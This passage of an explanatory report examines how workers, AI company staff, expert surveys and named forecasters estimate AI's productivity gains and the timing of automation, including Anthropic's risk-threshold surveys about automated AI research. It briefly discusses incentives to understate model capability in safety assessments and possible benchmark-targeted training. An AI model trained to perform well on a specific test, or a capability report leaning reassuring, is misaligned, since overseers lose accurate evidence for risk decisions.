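### Speed, value and the 4x claim

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported value of the work rose to only 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needs one.

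There are signs that even the value estimates are too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards thinking that these estimates were more accurate, but its staff may have overcorrected or may do different work. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

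The respondents also estimated that in March 2025, during the earlier trial, AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. Since the trial found that AI slowed people down, some respondents may be overestimating how much AI helped them then. But the respondents and the trial participants were different people with different jobs, and only about 2% of those METR contacted by email replied.

Anthropic's technical staff reported an even larger effect in the company's survey for Mythos Preview, where they estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research objects that Anthropic has made almost nothing public about how it conducted the survey, not even the question. METR later suspected that the estimates were too high, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude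 Mythos 5.1.

Misjudging the speed-up from AI changes how much of the job it seems to have taken over. A worker who believes AI makes them three times as fast would calculate, using the speed-up formula for a partly automated job, that it has taken over tasks that used to fill two thirds of their day. If the true speed-up is 1.2, those tasks filled only a sixth of it. The overestimate will lead the worker to expect the rest of the job to be automated much sooner.

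### When the worker sets the standard

Ho's standard, whether he would want to use what AI produces, is sensible for someone deciding how to work. But only he can apply it, and it may change without his noticing. He might become stricter as he learns to spot smaller faults from using better models, or more lenient as he gets used to correcting their work.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it surveyed 16 employees on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. It used their answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the key question was whether the model could take over an entry-level job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

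An employee who saw no chance of this would have to choose the same answer as one who put the chance at 45%. If all 16 employees had put it at 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. METR points out that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form.

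Following up on only the high answers also corrects mistakes in only one direction. Suppose three people misread the question and answer too high, and another three misread it and answer too low. If the company contacts only the first three, it corrects their errors but not the other three's.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its introduction described the survey as one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The heading above the key question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but only because of other evidence.

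In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview and did not follow up any answers.

| Model | First answers | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 16 did not choose "unlikely" | None said it met the threshold, but one never directly answered |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1 of 18 thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and 4 gave it a 50% chance with three months of work on its set-up | No follow-up |

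About 31% of employees took replacement seriously for Opus 4.6 and 28% for Mythos Preview, although Mythos Preview was much more capable. With so few people, this could easily be chance, and the questions may have differed. But employees may also have raised their standard as the models improved. The follow-up changed the Opus 4.6 result more than the move to Mythos Preview changed the first answers.

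The employees' reasons may be more useful than their votes. They said Mythos Preview was worse than an entry-level researcher at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its work, and that it had poorer taste. A forecaster can track these specific weaknesses from one model to the next.

Workers can also give AI too much credit. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff claimed it had made a major research contribution on its own. The company checked each claim and found the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what people had thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

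To judge whether Mythos 5.1 could replace its research staff, Anthropic relied mainly on its experience of using the model, and it reported no staff survey on the question. It also used an internal test called CoBench, which gives the model Anthropic's code, logs, messages and documents as they were on a past date. The model has to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved, and another model grades the answer. Anthropic thinks that any model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

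A fixed number is harder to change than a personal impression. But CoBench tests only diagnosis, so a score of 85% would not show that the model could replace anyone. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although the staff found Mythos somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos may have scored lower because its investigations in the test were shorter.

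### What AI researchers expected in 2024

Two years before these surveys, Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers for Epoch AI how far AI would automate their work over the next five years. Their answers ranged widely:

- Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from a plain-language description. By their accounts of how they spent their time, this could automate half or more of their work.
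- Four expected AI to become more helpful but to take over few tasks completely.
- Two expected only a modest effect. One described a productivity gain of 20% to 50% as an extremely optimistic upper limit.

The five years run until August 2029, but AI has already come close to what the two most optimistic researchers described. Agents at OpenAI now launch and monitor training runs, though they still fail often. It's harder to say whether AI has exceeded the pessimist's limit of 50%. Respondents to METR's survey reported a median threefold speed-up, which would put it above the limit, but METR's later trial found an average time saving of at most 18%, or a speed-up of about 1.2. Even a numerical forecast is hard to score if the only way to measure the result is to ask the workers.

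The researchers also disagreed about how much of their job an advance would cover. Owen showed them two tasks: replacing one component of a model and testing the result, and fixing a difficult bug. One researcher said that if AI could do the first task, it would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". The first researcher would work 2.5 times as fast by the speed-up formula, while the second would gain about 2% if AI saved three days in six months.

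Two experts can agree completely about what AI will be able to do and still give very different dates for when their own jobs will be automated. Some of this disagreement may be justified, because AI researchers do different kinds of work. But their answers also depend on guesses about how they spend their time, and keeping records for a week would improve those guesses.

The researchers were better at naming obstacles to automation than at agreeing on how fast it would come. They listed reliability, open-ended planning, using long documents, deep reasoning and novelty. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff still complained about models' poor checking and trouble with ambiguous projects, which closely match the first two obstacles. Deep reasoning has held up least well as an obstacle. One researcher had found GPT-4's reasoning too shallow for designing efficient code. In its best attempt at an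 Anthropic test of similar work, Mythos Preview made code run about 400 times as fast, a gain that the company equates with more than 40 hours of human work.

### Income, investors and the wish to see AI arrive

Fear of losing a salary probably doesn't explain much of Pew's result. Only 11% of workers were even somewhat concerned that machines would replace them, so most of those who expected their job to survive were not worried. Still, people who depend on a salary have a reason to hope that automation is far off, and that hope can influence their forecasts.

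People at AI companies may have the opposite interest, because predicting that AI will soon replace workers also advertises their product. Hvylya, a news site citing a TIME investigation, reports that one Anthropic product release cut software companies' market value by $300 billion. It also reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that half of all junior office jobs could be lost to AI in one to five years. Deep Ganguli, who leads Anthropic's research on the labour market, acknowledged "a real tension" in the company's position.

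AI companies can also benefit from making their models look less capable. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that can replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. A model that crossed it would need a more demanding risk assessment, so the company has an interest in finding that its models fall short. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's review of that finding, but did not use it.

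Amodei's warning and the safety reports can both be right, since they concern different jobs and different dates. A company's public statements and its risk reports are still likely to lean in opposite directions. A company's stake in a forecast is a reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

Some people have suspected that forecasters' predictions are influenced by a wish to live long enough to see AI. According to the "Maes–Garreau law", forecasters tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just before they expect to die. If so, a 30-year-old would predict AI in about 50 years, and a 70-year-old in about ten.

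Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this idea in 2012 with 95 published predictions of human-level AI. They compared the predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no such pattern. More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after making their prediction. A date in that range is close enough to interest an audience, and few people will remember to check the prediction when the date arrives.

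Armstrong and Sotala's result makes one form of wishful thinking less likely but doesn't rule out others, because their forecasters were predicting human-level AI, not the end of their own jobs. Someone who fears losing their income might instead predict that automation will arrive just after they retire. Pew's data weakly suggest this: 84% of workers under 30 expected their job to exist in 50 years, compared with 76% of those aged 50 and over. Younger workers have more to lose, but these groups are small and the difference could have other causes. A better test would record each forecaster's age and planned retirement date.

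### Forecasts that change the outcome

AI researchers can help bring about the automation they predict. When Anthropic published examples of Mythos Preview's mistakes, it mentioned that several employees had been working full time for months to fix such problems. A worker who publishes a list of tasks that AI fails at may likewise be telling AI companies what to train for next. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic specifically trained Mythos 5.1 for tasks like the NanoGPT speedrun, where the model did particularly well.

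This can lead to earlier automation of the listed tasks but not of the whole job, because the list leaves out the job's unwritten duties. A forecaster should therefore consider both how difficult the tasks are and which ones AI companies are trying to automate.

Forecasts can also influence investment, hiring and policy. Investors who believe that research will soon be automated may pay for the computing power that makes it so. Employers may stop hiring beginners because they expect AI to replace them, even if it can't yet do the work. A frightening forecast may instead persuade governments to slow AI development. These effects are hard to measure because rapid progress in AI changes both the forecasts and the investment.

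AI researchers also have to predict a feedback loop, since AI that speeds up their work will lead to better AI. This loop is weaker than the gains in individual productivity, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. Anthropic estimated in April that a fourfold gain in staff productivity would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two. To double the pace of progress, staff would have to be roughly 40 times as productive as they are without AI.

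If we assume that progress P and productivity U are related by P = U^e, with e constant, Anthropic's estimate gives e = log 2 / log 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold productivity gain then speeds up progress by about 1.3 times. The speed-up of 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's investigation in the autumn would need a productivity gain of about 17 times, which is more than any employee claimed in Anthropic's informal polls. Either progress depends more on productivity than Anthropic thought in April, or the 1.7 figure is too high.

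Workers take on different tasks when they use AI, which changes the job they are trying to forecast. Anthropic found that 8.6% of tasks in Claude Code were small improvements that people would normally have put off. Its staff also use AI for work outside their specialty. Security staff, for example, use it to understand unfamiliar code.

Nonessential extra work makes AI's share of the job look larger than it is. Suppose a researcher does 40 hours of essential work a week and AI adds small improvements that would have taken a person another 40. The essential work still takes the researcher 40 hours, but the researcher might conclude that the job is half automated because AI now does half of the total.

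People who no longer work without AI also lose their point of comparison. After a year or two, they may not know how long a task would take without it, so their estimates of how much AI helps become harder to trust just as AI becomes more important to the forecast.

### Remedies

Most of these errors have a known remedy, though people have tried some far more than others.

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Has anyone tried it? |
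|---|---|---|
| Choose the tasks and the pass mark in advance | A standard that moves | Yes. Becker and colleagues fixed the tasks before the random draw, and Epoch AI's later evaluations used written rubrics |
| Let someone else grade the work | Workers judging their own replacement | Yes. Outside experts reviewed the papers in the shadow evaluations |
| Hide whether a person or AI did the work | Prejudice for or against AI | Not by Ho or in the shadow evaluations, where the graders knew |
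| Forbid AI on randomly chosen tasks | Misjudging AI's help | Yes, but METR found that developers increasingly refuse |
| Accept any percentage as an answer | Answers that hide large differences | METR proposed it to Anthropic |
| Ask managers about their staff | Misjudging one's own productivity | METR recommends it but has not yet done it |
| Question the same people again later | Faulty memory | METR wants to do it |

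Blind grading would be easiest for short written work. A colleague could read two reports on the same question, one by a person and one by AI, and decide which to publish without knowing who wrote which. With a months-long research project, a grader would probably recognise the human version from office conversations.

Two colleagues with different jobs could test whether people exempt themselves by both forecasting when AI will be able to do each job. Suppose an analyst thinks AI will be able to do her job by 2034, and her colleague, a designer, thinks it will be able to by 2029. She then shows him her unwritten duties, and he forecasts again. If he moves to 2033, most of the gap came from what he didn't know about her work. If he stays at 2029, he may be underrating those duties or she may be exempting herself, and a third colleague who knows both jobs could help decide which.

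Outsiders can be less accurate than the people who do the job. In METR's 2025 trial, the economists and machine-learning experts knew the study's design and could earn money for a good forecast, but they overestimated AI's help by more than the developers did. A colleague or manager who knows the work but doesn't do it may be a better forecaster than a distant expert.

Another option is to tell forecasters about past errors before they answer. METR's staff had in effect already been warned this way, and they gave the lowest estimates in its survey. Researchers could test whether the warning makes people more accurate or only more cautious by giving it to a random half of a group and then measuring everyone's actual speed.

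The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to pay. METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance that people lose access for that month, which would make it more realistic. METR also hopes to survey the same people again, which would let it check their forecasts. The median respondent expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, up from twice as valuable in March 2026.

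## What large expert surveys say

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, which makes its surveys the longest record of repeated forecasts about automation. A large survey averages out the quirks of individual forecasters, but not the errors that most of them share.

### Four surveys and two milestones

AI Impacts asks about two very demanding milestones. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the exact definitions:

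- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- **Full automation of labor (FAOL)** exists when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both questions include instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

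The newest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Its figures below come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
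| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI publication venues. Through 2022 it invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Adding these venues didn't cause the earlier dates in the 2023 survey, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in that sample held very similar opinions to the rest.

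Low response rates are common in surveys of this size, but they would distort the results if people with strong views about AI were more likely to answer. To reduce this risk, AI Impacts paid participants and revealed little about the topic in advance. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Enthusiasts therefore probably did not dominate the sample, but most of the forecasts came from people who had given the question little thought.

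Researchers at the leading AI companies, who see new models first, are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts gives half of its survey respondents three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asks how likely a milestone is by each. It gives the other half three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks how many years it will be until the chance of the milestone reaches each one.

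Either way, a respondent supplies three points on a curve. Grace and colleagues then calculate the published date in three steps:

1. They fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%, with one number that sets the shape and another that stretches the curve over time.
2. They average the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to the milestone by date t, the group's probability is (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.
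3. They find the date at which the average reaches 50%.

The published date can differ a lot from the typical respondent's own median date. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents give FAOL an 80% chance by 2100, and the other 40 give it 5%. The average is 50%, so the published date is 2100, although most of the group expects FAOL well before then. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the data using the median across respondents instead.

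The fitted curve is also used to estimate dates far beyond the ones respondents considered. For example, two respondents might both give FAOL a 30% chance within 50 years, but one gives it 7% within 10 years and 13% within 20, while the other gives it 2% and 7%. The gamma curve fitted to the first person's answers reaches 50% after about 97 years, and the second person's after about 76. A difference of a few percentage points in the near-term answers, which few people could defend, moves the date by two decades. The second respondent is more sceptical about the near future but gets the earlier date because that curve rises more steeply later on.

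How the question is asked matters even more. In 2023, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Combining the two groups gave 24 years, or 2047. AI Impacts found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. People may treat the numbers on the form as a hint. Seeing 50 years on the form may make a long wait seem normal, while being asked for the year of a 90% chance may suggest that the milestone will almost certainly arrive.

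This framing effect doesn't explain the shift between surveys, because even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

### Why FAOL comes so much later than HLMI

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, because occupations consist of tasks. The forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore be no later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. The slowest task usually explains why a job's date comes after the dates for its other tasks, but it doesn't explain this gap because HLMI already includes every task.

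AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should have held similar views on average. Most of the gap must therefore have come from the questions themselves. Grace and colleagues mention several possible explanations but say they do not know the cause.

One possible explanation for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who fears a war or an economic collapse might therefore give a later date for FAOL. But the gap appears even in the near term, when there is little time for disruption. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, about four years after the survey, but did not give FAOL a 10% chance until 2037.

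Another possible cause is the order of the questions. Before the FAOL question, respondents predicted when four occupations would become automatable, then thought of an occupation they expected to be among the last and predicted a date for it. They therefore reached the FAOL question with an occupation in mind that seemed hard to automate, while people who read "every task" may have pictured typical tasks. This is the most convincing explanation because it predicts a gap in the observed direction, and AI Impacts could test it by asking half of the FAOL group about single occupations after the FAOL question instead of before.

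*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date differently, saying that FAOL also requires economic deployment, but the survey question expressly excludes deployment. Respondents may have considered adoption anyway, because "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy without workers, but they would then have been answering a different question from the one asked.

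The surveys alone don't establish which date is closer to what AI researchers believe. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years, close to the HLMI answer of 24 and far from the FAOL answer of 93. This weakly favours the earlier date, although the question covered only one area of AI at a time and the extrapolation assumes a constant rate of progress.

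AI Impacts' reanalysis combines the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single estimate, partly because others have quoted the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. A single estimate prevents people from picking the date that suits their argument. Combining the answers makes sense if both questions describe the same event and respondents erred in both directions. If only one question misled respondents, the combined estimate is worse than the answers to the other question.

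### The date for "AI researcher"

In the 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of automation by 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. They put their own occupation last of the four, decades after surgeons.

The later surveys gave later automation dates for truck driver, salesperson and surgeon than the 2016 survey did, but an earlier date for AI researcher. The 2023 dates for truck driver and salesperson were still before 2040. Grace and colleagues had to plot surgeon and AI researcher, among other milestones, on a separate scale running past 2150. All four dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The date for AI researcher moved by more than the 13 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but less than the 48 years for full automation of labor (FAOL).

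Workers tend to exempt their own jobs, which may explain part of this ranking, but respondents also gave late dates for research outside their own field. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. Most respondents are not mathematicians, so they seem to have thought research in general was hard for machines.

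The surveyed experts expected AI to be able to replicate a machine-learning paper and fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further for a particular purpose) fairly soon, but they put writing a new machine-learning paper among the distant milestones. This agrees with the evidence from OpenAI and the shadow evaluations, in which agents were better at carrying out research than at deciding what to pursue.

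The job may also be automated late because AI researchers work on whatever AI can't yet do, so each success moves them on to a harder problem. If machines could do that work better than people, they could presumably help automate the remaining occupations too. On this view, AI researcher belongs near the end of the list, but FAOL should follow soon after.

Finally, AI researchers ranked their own job last among only four occupations. The list doesn't include lawyers, economists or head teachers, so it can't show whether AI researchers think their job is safer from automation than other professional work. To separate bias from knowledge, AI Impacts could ask AI researchers and, say, mathematicians about both occupations. If each group expected its own job to be automated last, at least one of them would be wrong.

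### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, so it cannot track how individuals change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to do this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

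The institute sends out a new set of questions each month. Panellists usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles for each quantity, and explain their reasoning in writing. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's stated uncertainty.

The median expert in 2025 expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. This is a forecast of use, so it is weak evidence of whether AI could do the work alone. The experts also considered three scenarios for 2030, the fastest of which roughly matched what leaders of AI companies were predicting. On average, they expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that this scenario fitted best. This equals a 23% chance of rapid progress only if the whole panel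 will agree on which one did.

The most relevant LEAP forecast for this subject dates from April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
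- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is the 50% conditional probability multiplied by 80%. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 points puts the conditional probability at 62.5%. These figures are approximate, because multiplying the median answers to two questions doesn't necessarily give the median of the combined probability.

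The two surveys' forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. HLMI includes every physical task and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's AGI covers only non-physical work, and it may fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost five times as much as people do. AGI should therefore usually arrive first, even though it has to be on sale and outperform a very good professional. Yet AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, and LEAP's experts gave a later date for AGI after more than a year of further progress. The choice of respondents and the wording of the question evidently affect forecasts more than a year of news about AI does.

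Karger and colleagues' survey of economists and other groups also included research in its scenarios. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that the economists, on average, gave a 47% chance to "moderate" progress by 2030, in which AI can run partly autonomous research laboratories. They gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI can do years of research in days.

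### When forecasters predicted their own replacement

LEAP has also asked superforecasters when AI would beat them at forecasting, a cognitive job with an unusually clear measure of success. The Forecasting Research Institute published their answers in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that "bullish" was the wrong word for those answers and that the full report was more cautious than the institute's summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the question.

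Five months later the institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains that parity means the scores are statistically indistinguishable. He had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. He has worked with a company that builds AI forecasters.

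A benchmark of forecasting questions covers only part of the job, because someone still has to choose the questions and persuade a client to act on the answers. But progress on the measurable part was fast enough to change an experienced forecaster's mind within a year.

### Newer polls and company staff

The newest poll of AI researchers dates from October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

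| When AGI arrives | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| Never | 3.9% |

Two thirds of these researchers therefore expect AGI by 2031 or think it has arrived. This is far earlier than the forecasts in the larger surveys, but the poll's definition of AGI is much weaker, because a "wide range" of tasks can leave out the hardest ones. A small media poll can also attract people with strong opinions. Of the respondents, 26.2% said that AI could already speed up its own development in a cycle of self-improvement, and another 21.4% expected this within two years.

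Staff at AI companies also give early dates. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic survey in which more than half of the company's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. Only 5% of US workers expected the same of their own jobs. The two groups do different work, and Anthropic's staff use AI more effectively. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut a task's time to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Anthropic's employees also have an interest in the company's success.

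Researchers disagree about how much an expert's employer affects their forecast. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical that automated research would lead to explosive growth than those at AI companies. Murphy and colleagues, however, found only small differences between LEAP's academic, industry and policy experts. Both findings could be right, because most LEAP questions concern ordinary progress and adoption, while the interviews were about a feedback loop that company researchers may already be able to observe. LEAP's industry experts also may not share the views of Anthropic's staff.

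### Checking the early forecasts

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 50% chance that several tasks would be feasible for AI by 2028. Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to. Some tasks can already be checked:

| Task | 2023 forecast | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment processing website from scratch | 50% by 2028 | AI completes about half of METR's week-long software tasks, so this is very probably feasible |
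| Fine-tune an open language model without help | 50% by 2028 | Agents launch and monitor training runs at OpenAI, though they often fail, so this is probably feasible |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | About 20 years after a bestselling novel | Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

A third task expected by 2028 was to write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a particular hit artist. Checking whether AI can do this would require a blind listening test.

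The first two results fit the forecasts. An event with a 50% chance by 2028 may well happen in 2026, and two successes are too few to show that the researchers were too cautious. The mathematics forecast was off by decades, even if a strict judge would require AI to find the proof without a mathematician.

LEAP's experts have made errors in the same direction. In 2025 their median forecast gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem such as the Riemann hypothesis by 2040. When an event happens, a 60% forecast receives a modest Brier penalty of 0.16, but a quarter of the experts had given less than 30%, for a penalty of more than 0.49.

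Their near-term forecasts about programming proved wrong sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds because, as one reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had already solved three between them.

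In spring 2026 the experts forecast METR's 80% time horizon. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, which GPT-6 Astra has probably about reached already.

Superforecasters came closer, with a median of 2028 for the eight-hour horizon, but they haven't been reliably better than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions, some about AI, that had answers by mid-2025.

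These misses all concern mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer. Elsewhere, researchers have sometimes been too optimistic. Of 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates by the time of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The late date for the job of AI researcher rests partly on the belief that research is very hard for machines. The mathematical results are strong evidence against that belief in general, but weaker evidence against the view that choosing research directions is hard, because the surveys include no completed test of that.

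The distant dates also changed a lot between surveys. From 2022 to 2023, the nearer-term forecasts for 32 single tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the forecast for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years and the one for FAOL by 48. The FAOL date of 2098 is so unstable that it is poor evidence that any particular cognitive job will last until then. The surveys are more useful for showing how widely informed people disagree, and that their forecasts for both milestones have moved earlier each time AI Impacts has asked since 2022.

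## Individual forecasts, company targets and surveys compared

In large surveys of AI researchers, the median dates for AI that can replace all human workers range from the 2040s to the end of the century. Most people who regularly publish forecasts of AI progress expect AI to take over AI research by the early 2030s, and some expect it next year. AI companies have also named early dates, but these are targets, which differ from forecasts because they give no probability of success.

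### The newest dates from named forecasters

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

For most of 2026, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had disagreed by about two years on when there would be an automated coder, meaning an AI that could replace a company's programmers. The table shows their median dates.

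| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland worked with the same model and data. In April, according to the AI Futures Project, both lowered their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. In August a reader pointed out that their forecasts were not getting closer together, and Lifland and colleagues agreed that this was concerning.

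In April, Ajeya Cotra forecast that AI would match people at AI research around 2030. She may now expect it sooner. thezvi reports that, after METR's investigation at Anthropic, she wrote that the company seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this threshold is two years of progress in one year.

Ryan Greenblatt has both lowered and raised his forecast. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he roughly halved the probability he gave to full automation of AI R&D within three years. By April 2026 he had almost doubled his probability of it happening by the end of 2028, to just under 30%. A machine-written summary of his April post, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, gives early 2031 as his median for a milestone similar to Cotra's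 parity. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's April update, Greenblatt said his views were not very stable on reflection. METR's report has since given him a reason to revise his forecast again. According to thezvi, he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, whereas Lifland and colleagues calculate a factor of 1.7 from METR's estimates.

Other readers of the METR report were less convinced about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

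In early 2026, the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In 2020, the community's median forecast was about 50 years away. TechBullion doesn't state which definition of AGI the question used, so the 2033 date is hard to compare with the others.

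### Changes of direction since 2023

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the median dates of 15 people and groups. They all forecast roughly the same event, AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch acknowledges that some of their definitions fit only loosely. The dates moved in three phases:

- **2023 to early 2025:** Most forecasters moved their dates earlier. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, was an exception.
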